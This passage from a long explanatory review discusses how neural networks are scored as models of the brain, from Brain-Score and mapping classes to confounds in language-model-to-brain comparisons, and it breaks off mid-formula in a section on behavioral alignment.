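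Neurons in IT had long been hard to model. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) used large-scale computing to generate and test many networks with a broadly biological design, in which each layer builds on the one before. They did not design features by hand to imitate IT neurons. Among these networks, how well a network categorized objects correlated strongly with how well it predicted the responses of individual IT sites.

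If training for recognition also improved the match to IT, neuroscientists could expect each new network from engineers to predict neurons better than the last. By 2018, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand categories of photograph, had risen from about 58 percent for the early network AlexNet to about 85 percent. In *Brain-Score*, Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2018) tested whether the newer networks were also better models of the brain.

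### From recordings to a rank

The neural data came from an experiment by Majaj, Hong and others. Two macaques looked at 2,560 grayscale images, each showing one object pasted onto a natural background at a random position, size and angle. The objects belonged to eight categories, such as faces, chairs and planes. Each image appeared about 50 times, for a tenth of a second each time. Electrode arrays recorded from 168 sites in IT and 88 in V4, an earlier area of the ventral stream. A site's response to an image is its average firing rate between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the image appeared.

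Schrimpf and colleagues score a network by its neural predictivity, the correlation on held-out images between the responses measured at a neural site and those predicted from the network's activations. They compress each layer's activations to 1,000 principal components, then predict the responses from these components using partial least squares (PLS), a form of linear regression that builds a small number of new features one at a time. Each new feature is a weighted sum of the components, chosen to vary strongly and in step with the site's responses.

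The toy neuron from the first section shows how PLS chooses the weights. After each column's average over images 1 to 4 is subtracted, the products of unit A's activations and the neuron's responses add up to 24, and those for unit B add up to 8. The first PLS feature is therefore proportional to 3A + B. Doubling 3A + B and adding 4 gives 4 + 6A + 2B, the same formula as ordinary regression. One feature is enough here because the two units are uncorrelated and vary equally. Real units' activations are strongly correlated, and Schrimpf and colleagues use 25 features.

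In *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs*, Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues (2019) fit the map on 90 percent of the images, test it on the other 10 percent, and repeat with different splits until every image has been in the test set. The score for an area is the median correlation over its sites, and for most networks they report the score of the layer that predicts the area best. Dividing all the networks' scores for an area by the same noise ceiling would not change their ranking.

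The leaderboard also includes behavior. In the 2018 version, 1,472 people saw an image for a tenth of a second and chose which of two objects it had shown. The behavioral score measures whether a network tends to make mistakes on the same images as people and to confuse the objects in them with the same wrong alternatives, so a network that never made a mistake would not get a perfect score. Schrimpf and colleagues divide this score by a noise ceiling.

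The overall Brain-Score was at first the plain average of the V4, IT and behavioral scores. Kubilius and colleagues added a timing score, which compares how long a network and a monkey's IT take to produce a response from which a decoder can identify the object. Networks with very different scores can have the same average. A network that scored 0.65, 0.60 and 0.35 on the original three tests would tie with one that scored 0.50, 0.55 and 0.55. Schrimpf and colleagues also note that a test on which all networks score alike has little influence on the average.

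### What the ranking is supposed to show

Schrimpf and colleagues want to draw conclusions about mechanism, and they assume that the networks that function most like the brain will contain the mechanisms most like the brain's. On this view, the top network is a hypothesis about how the brain works, and its builders can call it the "current best understanding of how the brain actually works". Schrimpf (2020), in *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence*, adds that such hypotheses make definite predictions, which neural and behavioral data can prove wrong. No score on the leaderboard tests the assumption that similar function implies similar mechanisms. Bowers and colleagues, among others, object that such inferences about mechanism rest on correlations.

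DenseNet-169, ResNet-101 and CORnet-S topped the first Brain-Score ranking. Across a wide range of networks, many of them small and randomly assembled, recognition accuracy correlated with Brain-Score at 0.92. Among networks with at least 70 percent accuracy on ImageNet, the correlation was no longer significant, and Brain-Scores ranged from roughly 0.52 to 0.56. Two of the best networks on ImageNet predicted human behavior considerably worse than the older ResNet-101. No network predicted all of the reliable variation in the data, and Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that none had captured all the relevant mechanisms.

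CORnet-S shows how the ranking can guide research. Its designers assigned its four parts in advance to V1, V2, V4 and IT, whereas for other networks the scores determine which layer best matches each area. Three of the four parts are recurrent, meaning they feed their output back into themselves. The network reached 73.1 percent on ImageNet and led the leaderboard with far fewer layers than its rivals. Kubilius and colleagues then varied its circuitry and found that recurrence was the main predictor of both its Brain-Score and its ImageNet accuracy. This supports a claim about mechanism better than the rank alone does, because they changed one part of the design and measured the effect, though only on the model.

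Among the models that classify images best, further gains in classification accuracy have still not brought matching gains in predicting neural activity. Lindsey and Issa (2024) cite several studies that found this and take it as a reason to look for training goals other than recognition.

### Very different networks tie

A ranking is informative only if its scores separate good models from bad ones. In *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*, Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024) made controlled comparisons among 224 networks to examine the separate effects of design, training goal and training images. They found that many networks predicted the brain about equally well even though their internal representations clearly differed. The variety of training images influenced the score most consistently. They suggest that the usual methods of linking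 models to brains may be too flexible.

That flexibility depends on the mapping class, the set of transformations a researcher allows when fitting one system's activity to another's. One-to-one matching is a strict class, since each unit must stand for a single neuron. Allowing any linear map is much looser. The map can give zero weight to features that the brain lacks and a large weight to features that the network barely expresses, so two quite different layers can yield the same predictions.

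In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) tested 47 newer networks on fMRI recordings of ten people watching more than 1,000 three-second video clips. They scored each network in 19 visual areas, using both RSA and ridge regression. Some networks had learned to label objects or actions, some to match pictures with captions, and some to predict hidden parts of videos. Another 26 had the same design, learned from the same indoor photographs, and differed only in their task.

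The table gives some of the RSA scores. A score of 1 means that the network resembles a person's brain area as closely as the same area in another person does, on average. V6 belongs to the dorsal stream, a second set of visual areas.

| Network | What it learned to do | V1 | V4 | V6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Label objects | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| SimCLR ResNet-50 | Represent images without labels | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
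| CLIP ResNet-50 | Match images with captions | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| VGGT | Recover the 3D layout of a scene | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| V-JEPA 2 (giant) | Predict hidden parts of videos | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.86 |

In V4, the first four networks score within 0.02 of one another, although one of them learned to reconstruct space and another to match captions. V-JEPA 2 leads in these three areas, but in PIT, a later ventral area, it scores 0.34 and the CLIP network scores 0.46.

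To decide which differences are too small to matter, Höfling and colleagues repeatedly drew ten people at random from the ten, allowing repeats, and recomputed the best network's average score each time. This gives a 95 percent interval, and any network whose average falls inside it counts as effectively equivalent to the best. Most areas had several such networks. With only ten people the intervals are fairly wide, so some of the ties may reflect a shortage of data rather than real equality. The ranking did separate strong networks from weak ones, since the 26 networks trained on indoor scenes consistently came last.

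Networks may tie because the scores mostly reflect what good networks have in common. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) compared networks with different designs, tasks and training images and found that they share a set of dimensions, which were also the ones that best matched human fMRI data. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of these dimensions had little effect on its representational similarity to the brain. If this explanation is right, a network's score depends little on what is distinctive about how it recognizes objects.

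### Using a second brain as the yardstick

A noise ceiling is an estimate of how well a perfect model of one individual could predict that individual's neural activity. Researchers can instead measure how well another individual's brain predicts it, a score called the brain-to-brain baseline. This baseline may be a fairer comparison for a model of human vision in general, which can hardly be expected to capture what is peculiar to one person.

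Höfling and colleagues calculated this baseline in two ways. For the lower estimate, they predicted one person's activity from one other person's and averaged the results over 50 pairs. For the higher estimate, they predicted one person's activity from the average of nine others. The best networks matched or beat the lower estimate in almost all areas under ridge regression, but not under RSA, as the table shows.

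A network can predict one person's recorded brain responses better than a second person's recording does and still be the worse model, because the second recording is noisy and the network's activations are not. Suppose two people have exactly the same underlying responses, and half the variance in each recording is noise. The two recordings then correlate at only 0.50. A network whose activations correlate at 0.75 with the true responses would correlate with either recording at 0.75 × √0.5, or 0.53. Correcting each correlation for the noise in the recordings it uses gives the second brain a score of 0.50/√(0.5 × 0.5) = 1 and the network a score of 0.53/√0.5 = 0.75.

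Averaging nine brains removes much of this noise, so Höfling and colleagues think the higher baseline may be the more meaningful target. They also doubt that small differences between normalized scores mean much when a model leaves so much variance unexplained.

### The NeuroAI Turing Test

Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether its behavior could be told apart from a human's. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) extend this test to internal activity in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*. A model of a whole organism passes if its behavior and internal activity differ from an individual's by no more than individuals differ from each other. A model of one brain area has to meet this standard only for that area's activity.

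The researcher first chooses a measure M, such as RSA or a regression score, and corrects it for noise. Let Xᵢ be the recordings from individual i and Xₘ the activations of the model for the same stimuli. The measure gives two sets of values:

brain to brain: M(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) for every pair of different individuals

model to brain: M(Xₘ, Xᵢ) for every individual

A statistical test then compares the two sets. The model passes if the test finds no significant difference and the model is not systematically further from the individuals than they are from one another, as measured by a summary such as the mean.

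Feather and colleagues applied the comparison to the monkey recordings that Brain-Score uses. They report that models of IT reach about 90 percent of the agreement between animals, and that models of mouse visual cortex come close to that figure. Although a gap remains, they conclude that these recordings can do little more to separate good models and that the field needs new recordings. The gap is wide in other areas. The best models fall far short of the agreement between animals in monkey dorsomedial frontal cortex, recorded in work on predicting physical events, and short of the agreement between people in human auditory cortex.

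Poor data make the test easy to pass. If the recordings contain few neurons, few images or a lot of noise, individuals will seem to agree less than they do, and a mediocre model will fit in among them. Small numbers of animals cause a related problem. The recordings behind the IT score come from two monkeys, so a regression gives two brain-to-brain values, one in each direction, and two model-to-brain values. At worst, both of the model's values are below both brain-to-brain values. Chance alone would produce this order one time in six, so a rank test could never reject any model at the usual 5 percent level. The verdict would then depend entirely on comparing the means, and there is no fixed threshold for that comparison.

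Feather and colleagues reply that this is a limitation of the datasets, not the test. Researchers can measure how agreement between animals grows with more neurons, images or repetitions, and plan their recordings accordingly. In mouse visual cortex, adding stimuli raised the agreement. Feather and colleagues treat a pass as provisional, meaning that the present data can't rule the model out, and recommend trying the model on harder stimuli and with other measures. This is reasonable, but it makes a pass much weaker evidence than the test's name suggests.

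The choice of measure (M) also affects the result. Höfling and colleagues found that the same networks reached the baseline under ridge regression but not under RSA. Feather and colleagues accept this dependence and say that each measure defines its own test, suited to its own scientific question. For regression, they recommend the strictest mapping class that the question allows, but this recommendation doesn't specify how to identify that class.

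### The strictest map that still works between animals

Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, propose choosing the mapping class by comparing animals with each other. Their inter-animal transform class is the strictest set of functions that maps activity between individuals, within a given brain area, as accurately as possible. One class is stricter than another if it is a proper subset of the other, as one-to-one matchings are of linear maps. Researchers should then use the class that works between two mice to compare a network with a mouse. They should also fit it in both directions, since each mouse's activity can be predicted from the other's.

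Thobani and colleagues began with artificial animals whose workings they knew. These were copies of a network that models mouse visual cortex, each trained from different starting weights and with the images in a different order. Linear regression predicted one copy's activity from another's only moderately well in the middle layers. The cause was the activation function, the fixed curve that turns a unit's summed input into its output. In these networks it was softplus, which turns an input x into ln(1 + eˣ).

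Suppose a unit in one copy receives inputs of −2, 0 and 2 for three images, and a unit in the other copy receives 2, 0 and −2. Multiplying by −1 turns one list into the other. After softplus, the first unit's outputs are 0.13, 0.69 and 2.13, and the second's are the same numbers in reverse order. The best straight line from one to the other explains only 78 percent of the variance. In the simulated population, the inputs to each layer were close to linearly related between copies, the activation function made the relation less linear, and it was close to linear again at the inputs to the next layer. Thobani and colleagues compare this alternation to a zipper.

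The "zippering transform" undoes the activation function, applies a linear map and then applies the activation function again. It predicted one copy's activity from another's substantially better than linear regression did. A seven-layer network, trained on a million activity patterns to estimate the highest accuracy possible for this mapping, did not do substantially better than the zippering transform.

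Thobani and colleagues then tested the transforms on neural recordings from 31 mice and six brain areas. An approximate version of the zippering transform again predicted best, followed by linear regression. Soft matching, which pairs individual neurons but allows for populations of different sizes, did worst. In human fMRI data, zippering came close to ridge regression but was no better. Thobani and colleagues suggest that each voxel pools too many neurons for the effect of the activation function to be detectable.

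### Does accurate prediction cost specificity?

Thobani and colleagues argue that many researchers are wrong to assume a trade-off between flexible maps, which predict well but make different mechanisms look alike, and strict maps, which tell mechanisms apart but predict poorly. A specific method must distinguish different mechanisms and also match the same mechanism across two individuals, and a map that is too strict fails to make that match.

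They measure specificity with a silhouette score. For a brain area in one animal, let a be its average dissimilarity to the same area in other animals, and b its average dissimilarity to other areas. The score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The invented numbers below show how it can fall at both extremes.

| Mapping class | a (same area) | b (other areas) | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very strict | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
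| Intermediate | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Very flexible | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

In each population Thobani and colleagues studied, the class of mapping that predicted best also separated the areas well. In the simulated animals, zippering had higher specificity than soft matching, linear regression or the seven-layer network. In mice, soft matching was less specific than ridge regression and zippering, and in humans ridge regression was the most specific. Thobani and colleagues conclude that researchers do not have to choose between predicting activity accurately and identifying the right mechanism.

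The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that a stricter map is not always a more specific one. These scores measure whether a map can distinguish one brain area or network layer from another. A map that separates V1 from V4 need not separate two models that produce the same V1 activity by different means. When Thobani and colleagues compared four candidate models of mouse cortex and averaged both directions of mapping, the classes of map they tried separated the models about equally well.

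Mapping in both directions may prove the more useful proposal. In the CKA example, layer Y predicted layer Z perfectly, and only the reverse fit exposed the feature that Z lacked. Similarly, a network may contain everything needed to predict a brain area along with much that the area lacks, and only a fit from brain to network will reveal the excess. Thobani and colleagues tested this on networks trained with a spatial constraint meant to reproduce the layout of visual cortex. Regression from network to brain barely distinguished these networks from ones trained without the constraint. The reverse regression separated them strongly and favored a moderate constraint, the same setting that best reproduced that layout in earlier work.

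The reverse fit has its own weakness, because experimenters record only a sample of the brain. If a unit's counterpart was not recorded, a correct model loses points for a feature that the animal does have. Thobani and colleagues plan to study this problem. They also acknowledge that different starting weights may poorly imitate the differences between real animals, and that they compared only a few mapping classes and did not search for the best one.

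The definition of "stricter" ranks two classes of functions only when one contains the other. Zippering transforms and linear maps each include functions that the other lacks, so neither is stricter by this definition, and the choice between them depends on accuracy and specificity scores.

### A brain area's relations to other areas

Höfling and colleagues keep the usual measures but apply them to more than one area at a time. Their alignment pattern analysis scores how well one person's activity in an area such as V1 matches each visual area in another person. The list of scores is the area's alignment pattern. For a network, they take the layer that best matches V1 and score it against the same areas. The correlation between the two lists measures how similarly the layer and V1 relate to the rest of the visual system.

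In the invented example below, two networks match V1 equally well.

| | V1 | V2 | V4 | MT | Correlation with V1's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's V1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | |
| Network P | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.00 |
| Network Q | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.45 |

This would count as a tie in an ordinary ranking for V1, but network Q matches later areas at least as well as it matches V1. Höfling and colleagues argue that a good model of V1 should not be able to predict later areas linearly, because features become more complex from one stage of the visual system to the next.

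In the video dataset, the patterns were very similar from person to person and differed between areas. No network matched a person's patterns as closely as other people did. The V-JEPA 2 networks, which had the highest overall scores, matched the patterns of most areas poorly, and under linear regression they predicted V1 and higher areas about equally well. Höfling and colleagues then counted a network as a candidate for an area only if it was equivalent to the best network on both score and pattern. This drastically reduced the number of candidates for most areas and ruled out the V-JEPA 2 networks for most of them.

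To check that the patterns reflect real features of the brain, the researchers compared them with maps of the nerve fibers connecting the areas, averaged over 1,065 people. The patterns and maps agreed better than chance in six of the 19 areas (the early areas V1, V2 and V3, and three areas of the dorsal stream). For the other 13, the only evidence that a pattern is characteristic of an area is its consistency across people.

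Correlation ignores the overall level of the scores, so a network that resembled every area only slightly, but in the right proportions, would match the pattern as well as network P. Requiring a high score for the area itself guards against this. It is harder to avoid rejecting a good model. A layer that contained all of V1's features along with some more complex ones would fail, although part of it might be an excellent model of V1.

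Höfling and colleagues think the evidence a model needs depends on its use. A high score on the usual measures may be enough if the aim is to predict responses, for instance to choose stimuli for an experiment. For claims that a network computes as the brain does, they ask for more, including causal tests, and count matching alignment patterns as only part of the evidence.

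## What else can produce a high score

A model can get a high predictive score for reasons that have little to do with how it works. One such reason is a confound, a property reflected in both the model's features and the brain data that would raise the score whatever the model computes. For example, if a network's activations and the activity in a reader's language areas both grow with the number of words in a sentence, a regression can partly predict the responses to new sentences from length alone. Testing on held-out sentences doesn't remove the problem, because length affects both the network and the reader in those sentences too.

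Much of the debate about confounds concerns language models, because researchers have used these models' scores to argue that the brain understands language partly by predicting what comes next.

### Scores close to the ceiling

In *The neural architecture of language*, Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) extended the Brain-Score approach from vision to language. They gave 43 language models the same text that people had read or heard during brain recordings. The recordings came from the language network, a set of areas that respond more to sentences than to strings of nonwords. Each model's score was its neural predictivity divided by an estimated noise ceiling.

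The table shows the results for GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to predict the next word, which did best overall.

| Dataset | Recording | What people did | Estimated ceiling (correlation) | GPT2-XL, share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | fMRI | Read short passages, one sentence at a time | 0.32 | Close to 100 percent |
| Sentences | Electrodes on the brain | Read 52 sentences, one word at a time | 0.17 | Close to 100 percent |
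| Stories | fMRI | Listened to eight stories | 0.20 | 32 percent |

Models that were better at predicting the next word also had higher brain scores, with an average correlation of 0.44 across the datasets. Performance on other language tasks did not correlate with brain scores. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that predictive processing fundamentally shapes how the brain understands language.

Models that did well on the passages tended to do well on the sentences and the stories too, with correlations of 0.50 and 0.63. This suggests that the scores did not come from a quirk of one dataset, but a confound present in all three could produce the same consistency.

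Scores near 100 percent are also less impressive than they sound, because the ceilings are low. With a ceiling of 0.32, even a perfect model would explain only about 10 percent of the variance in the measured responses. Schrimpf and colleagues obtained their ceilings by extrapolation, and Maier and colleagues later found that a common form of extrapolation underestimates the ceiling.

### Predicting words or capturing language in general

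Antonello and Huth (2024) argue in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* that learning to predict words is just one of many ways to discover useful features of language. On this view, models trained on next-word prediction get high brain scores because their features are useful for many purposes, whether or not the brain predicts words.

They took 97 sets of features from language models, translation models and networks that do tasks such as labeling parts of speech. They used each set to predict fMRI responses from five people who had listened to about five hours of podcast stories. They then measured what else each set could predict. To keep large sets from having an advantage when comparing sets, they compressed the information relevant to each one into 20 dimensions.

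| What the features had to predict | Correlation with brain prediction |
|---|---|
| The next word | 0.85 |
| The other sets of features, on average | 0.86 |
| Features from an English-to-German translation model | 0.78 |

If the first correlation showed that the brain aims to predict words, the last would show that it aims to translate English into German, a language none of the five participants spoke fluently. Antonello and Huth conclude that researchers cannot infer what the brain is trying to do from such correlations.

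Antonello and Huth also compared layers within one model. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, and their ability to predict the next word rises almost steadily up to the last. Their ability to predict brain activity peaks earlier and then drops sharply. The researchers fitted one encoding model with layer 9, another with layer 12 and a third with both. If any part of the brain held predictions of the next word, layer 12 should have explained some activity there that layer 9 did not. Layer 12 added nothing significant anywhere in the cortex, while layer 9 explained some variance that layer 12 missed.

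Predictive coding is the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and learns from its errors. Its defenders can reply that the brain may predict meanings instead of particular words, or that prediction may have shaped the language system without producing word-by-word forecasts that a scanner could detect. Antonello and Huth consider this reply plausible but want its supporters to say what evidence would count against it.

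Goldstein and colleagues, and separately Caucheteux and colleagues, looked for more direct evidence of predictive coding. Both groups found that brain activity is slightly easier to predict when the features include words the listener has not yet heard. Antonello and Huth reply that a good summary of what someone has heard so far will contain some information about what comes next, even if the brain never makes a prediction. They argue that encoding models do not currently support predictive coding, though they do not reject it.

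### How the order of the data can raise a score

Schrimpf and colleagues' scores also depended on how they divided the data. They assigned sentences to the fitting and test sets at random, so sentences from the same passage could end up in both. The resemblance between neighboring brain responses could then raise a model's score.

Suppose a voxel's responses to the four sentences of one passage are 8, 7, 9 and 8, and its responses to the four sentences of another are 3, 4, 2 and 3. A researcher holds out the third sentence of each passage and fits a model whose only input is which passage a sentence comes from. The model predicts the average of the remaining responses in each passage, 7.67 and 3.33, while the measured responses are 9 and 2. Compared with always predicting the overall average of 5.5, the model explains 85 percent of the variance, although it uses no information about the sentences'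 wording. If the researcher holds out a whole passage instead, the model has no responses from that passage to average and explains none of the variance.

*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) builds a model of this kind for the same three datasets. The model represents neighboring sentences in a passage as similar and different passages as unrelated, and it contains no information about language. With random splits, it predicted the passage data better than GPT2-XL did.

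They then measured how much of the variance explained by GPT2-XL is also explained by a simpler model. Suppose GPT2-XL alone explains 4 percent of the variance, the simpler model explains 3.5 percent, and the two together explain 4.5 percent. GPT2-XL adds 1 percentage point to what the simpler model explains. That is a quarter of GPT2-XL's 4 percent, so the simpler model accounts for the other 75 percent. By this measure, the model without language accounted for 82 percent of the variance GPT2-XL explained in one of the two passage experiments and 63 percent in the other.

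Random splits reversed the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers. The early and late layers scored highest with random splits, while the middle layers scored highest when whole passages were held out. Across layers, the two sets of scores correlated at −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other.

### What remains with whole passages held out

Feghhi and colleagues next held out whole passages and added simple features one group at a time. Each row of the table includes the features in the rows above it.

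| Features | Share of GPT2-XL's success, first experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 39 percent | 61 percent |
| Fixed word vectors | 81 percent | 90 percent |
| The sense in which each word is used | 86 percent | 93 percent |
| Sentence structure | 90 percent | 98 percent |

A fixed word vector doesn't change with context, so "mouse" gets the same list of numbers whether it means an animal or a computer device. Most of GPT2-XL's success on this dataset therefore required no understanding of words in context. GPT2-XL explained only about 3.4 percent of the variance on average, before any correction for noise.

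The position of a word in its sentence accounted for 82 percent of GPT2-XL's success on the sentence dataset. On the story dataset, GPT2-XL did no better than chance when whole stories were held out for testing.

Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, extended the analysis to 45 models, including newer ones. When whole passages, sentences or stories were held out, next-word prediction correlated significantly with brain scores only if the comparison included models with fixed word vectors. These models do worse on both measures, so the correlation came from a gap between two classes of model. Among models that use context, better next-word prediction did not reliably go with a higher brain score. The agreement between datasets that Schrimpf and colleagues had reported also mostly disappeared among these models.

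Scores also depend on how researchers combine the activations for a sentence's word fragments, because the passage data contain only one brain response per sentence. Schrimpf and colleagues used the activations at the last fragment, which favors models that process text only from left to right, like GPT2-XL, over models that process it in both directions. With this method, left-to-right transformers scored significantly higher in 51 percent of comparisons between the two types. When Hadidi and colleagues averaged or summed the activations over the whole sentence instead, the figure fell below 10 percent.

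### Is position only a nuisance?

These results severely weaken the original argument from the three datasets, but they do not show that language models and brains have nothing in common. Word position, for instance, may be more than a confound. In the sentence dataset, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word, and the researchers who recorded it linked this rise to the process of building the sentence's meaning. A feature that numbers the words will predict the rise whatever causes it. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the predictable activity reflects position itself, linguistic content that changes with position, or both.

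The datasets are also small, which may put language models at a disadvantage. A regression on GPT2-XL must fit 1,600 weights per voxel from a few hundred sentences, so noise affects it more than it affects a regression on a few simple features. Feghhi and colleagues say that the gap between simple and complex features may be much larger in datasets with many hours of recordings per person. Hadidi and colleagues add that studies with longer, more natural stories often find that models that predict words better have higher brain scores. They reviewed 28 studies that used other datasets, and only one used random splits.

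Later work has modified the original claims. *From Language to Cognition* (2025) used a larger set of brain benchmarks and found that models still have room to improve on them, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that GPT2-XL had nearly reached the ceiling. It also found that the correlation between next-word prediction and brain scores fades once models surpass human language proficiency. It concludes that language models are good models of the language network mainly because they capture the formal structure of language, such as grammar, and not because of broader abilities such as reasoning.

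*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes language models trained to predict brain activity poorly while still modeling the same text well. These models lost linguistic competence, especially on tasks involving meaning and grammar. We would have little reason to expect this loss if brain scores reflected only sentence length and position. But Antonello and Huth's explanation would also predict it, since removing generally useful features should harm both brain prediction and performance on language tasks.

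### Networks with random weights

Schrimpf and colleagues had also found that untrained networks, with random weights, predict brain activity well above chance once the linear map has been fitted. They suggested that the design of transformers makes them somewhat brain-like even before training.

In the passage dataset, Feghhi and colleagues found that two simple features, sentence length and position, accounted for 98 percent of the untrained GPT2-XL's success in one experiment and all of it in the other. Hadidi and colleagues obtained similar results in all three datasets with position and word rate, the number of words per sentence or scan.

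An untrained GPT2-XL can carry information about a sentence's position in a passage. The model adds a vector to each word fragment according to the fragment's position in the text. Before training, these vectors are random, but they are the same for every passage, so sentences in the same position get similar activations.

The activation function, GELU, makes the summed output depend on sentence length. It leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and shrinks negative ones toward zero, so an input of 1 becomes 0.84 and an input of −1 becomes −0.16. If the two inputs are equally common, the average output is 0.34 instead of zero. The outputs then sum to about 3.4 for a 10-word sentence and 6.8 for a 20-word one.

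### More features, higher scores

Random features can also predict well simply because there are many of them. Suppose a set of stimuli varies in D independent properties, all equally variable, and a neuron responds to some weighted sum of them. A network with random weights has d units, each of which computes its own random mixture of the properties. Given enough data to fit the map, the share of the neuron's variance that the network explains is on average

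d / D

as long as d is no larger than D. With 1,000 properties, 100 random units explain 10 percent of the variance and 500 explain half. The wider network has not learned anything about the neuron. It just preserves more of the stimulus for the regression to use.

Larger language models usually have wider layers, and therefore more features, which matters for claims that they are better models of the brain. *From Language to Cognition* found that model size does not reliably predict brain scores after controlling for the number of features. The rise in brain scores with model size that Antonello, Vaidya and Huth reported may therefore partly reflect layer width.

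However, extra features can make predictions worse when recordings are short and noisy, even with ridge regression. Having many features is also not necessarily a flaw in a model, since the brain may itself represent many properties. A fairer comparison is between a trained network and the same number of random features.

### A set of controls that no model passed

*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) made this comparison as part of a much stricter test. The main data came from three sets of brain recordings made while people followed natural language. Two used electrodes inside or on the brain, and the third used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head.

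A result had to meet four requirements to pass. The model's features had to predict held-out activity better than both simple nuisance features and the best of a set of severe controls. The pattern of the model's matches across recording sites had to resemble the pattern found between brains. Removing one kind of information from the features, such as sentence boundaries, had to reduce accuracy more for predictions that should depend on that information than for others. Finally, the score had to come close enough to the agreement between brain recordings.

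The severe controls included random features of the same width, random features that changed as smoothly over time as the real ones, and the model's own features shifted in time. None of the 146 final results met any of the four requirements. Less demanding tests would have found many apparent successes. For example, the model's features beat the nuisance features in 196 of 414 predictive comparisons, but a severe control did at least as well in all 196.

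A test that nothing passes may be unable to detect anything. Jia therefore planted an artificial signal in simulated data, and the signal passed all four requirements. Jia also used one brain recording in place of the model. In one electrode dataset, 744 of 864 comparisons between repeated recordings met the requirement on patterns across sites. In the other, comparisons between different people did not pass overall.

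The result applies to a narrow set of cases. Of the 146 results, 134 come from the MEG dataset, and the six language models are small, with at most 1.7 billion parameters. Only 35 of the 414 predictive comparisons had a positive correlation with brain activity. This suggests the features predicted little even before the controls were applied, so the study is less informative about why language models succeed on datasets where they predict well.

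The controls may also remove real effects, as Jia acknowledges. Some are altered versions of the language model's features, such as those with the layer labels swapped or the context reversed, and still contain information about language. If the real features don't score higher than such a control, that may show only that the particular layer or word order doesn't matter. The real features also have to score higher than the best of at least eight controls, so a model that is only slightly better than each of them will often score below whichever happened to do best on that data.

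Jia does not conclude that language models and brains are unrelated. Earlier studies tested whether a model's features predict brain activity, and a model can pass that test and still fail a test of stronger claims about structure and mechanism.

### Replacing the brain with a known network

Researchers never know which model of a real brain is right, however many controls they add. Han, Poggio and Cheung avoided this problem in *System Identification of Neural Systems* (2023) by replacing the brain with an artificial network whose design they knew. They recorded this target network's activations, compared them with those of six candidates and checked whether the candidate with the same design scored highest.

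The six vision networks had very different designs. Three were convolutional, one was recurrent, one was a transformer and one was a mixer, which alternates between combining information across patches of an image and within each patch. In most cases the matching candidate had the same design as the target but different starting weights. The conditions were much easier than in neuroscience, with no noise, activations from up to 3,000 units per layer and the right design always among the candidates.

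Linear regression identified the right design for most layers. For some layers of ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, the best match was CORnet-S, a recurrent network that once led Brain-Score. A researcher who treated ResNet18 as an unknown brain might have concluded that it was recurrent. CKA ranked the right design first for every target tested, although some wrong candidates scored nearly as high.

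To measure how clearly a score separates right from wrong, Han and colleagues defined an identifiability index:

(score of the right design − average score of the others) / (sum of the two)

The index is the difference between the right design's score and the average score of the others, divided by their sum. If the right design scores 0.8 and the others average 0.6, the index is 0.2/1.4, or 0.14. The index was higher for natural photographs and images of objects than for images of texture and noise, even in early layers. Brain-Score used texture and noise images for the early visual areas V1 and V2, so its comparisons there may have been less informative than they could have been.

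Neuroscientists often want to know whether the brain uses a general kind of computation, such as convolution or attention between distant parts of an image, and they rarely expect a candidate to match the brain in every detail. Han and colleagues therefore compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three targets whose exact designs were not among the candidates. The two families' CKA scores did not differ significantly in 15 of the target layers, and their regression scores did not differ significantly in 10. Even where the averages differed, the scores of individual networks from the two families often overlapped, so a study with only a few candidates could pick the wrong family.

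Han and colleagues offer both an optimistic and a pessimistic reading of their results. Several findings support the optimistic one. Regression and CKA usually identified the right design, especially in deeper layers. CKA also separated the candidates more clearly when it used all the target's units, so larger recordings should help. In the real brain scores that Han and colleagues examined, networks designed to imitate known properties of V1 scored best in that area, which suggests that the scores can detect relevant biology when a model includes it.

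However, the methods made mistakes even though the test was easier than any real experiment. AlexNet also predicted recordings from monkey visual cortex about as well as it predicted another copy of AlexNet. Han and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers may not be able to learn much more about a network's design from such scores. They suggest testing anatomy separately, or choosing stimuli to which the designs should respond differently. For example, if every unit in a network receives input from the whole image, distant parts of a picture should interact at a stage where they would not in a network with only local connections.

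### When the true model loses

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, added realistic noise to this kind of test and used behavior instead of brain activity. Their data came from an experiment in which people saw three photographs at a time and chose the odd one out, giving about 4.5 million judgments on 1,854 images.

They fitted a linear transformation of each network's activations so that the similarities between images predicted these choices. The more alike two images are, the more likely the third is to be the odd one out. If Sₐᵦ is the similarity of images a and b, the probability of choosing c is

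exp(Sₐᵦ / T) / (sum of the same expression over all three pairs)

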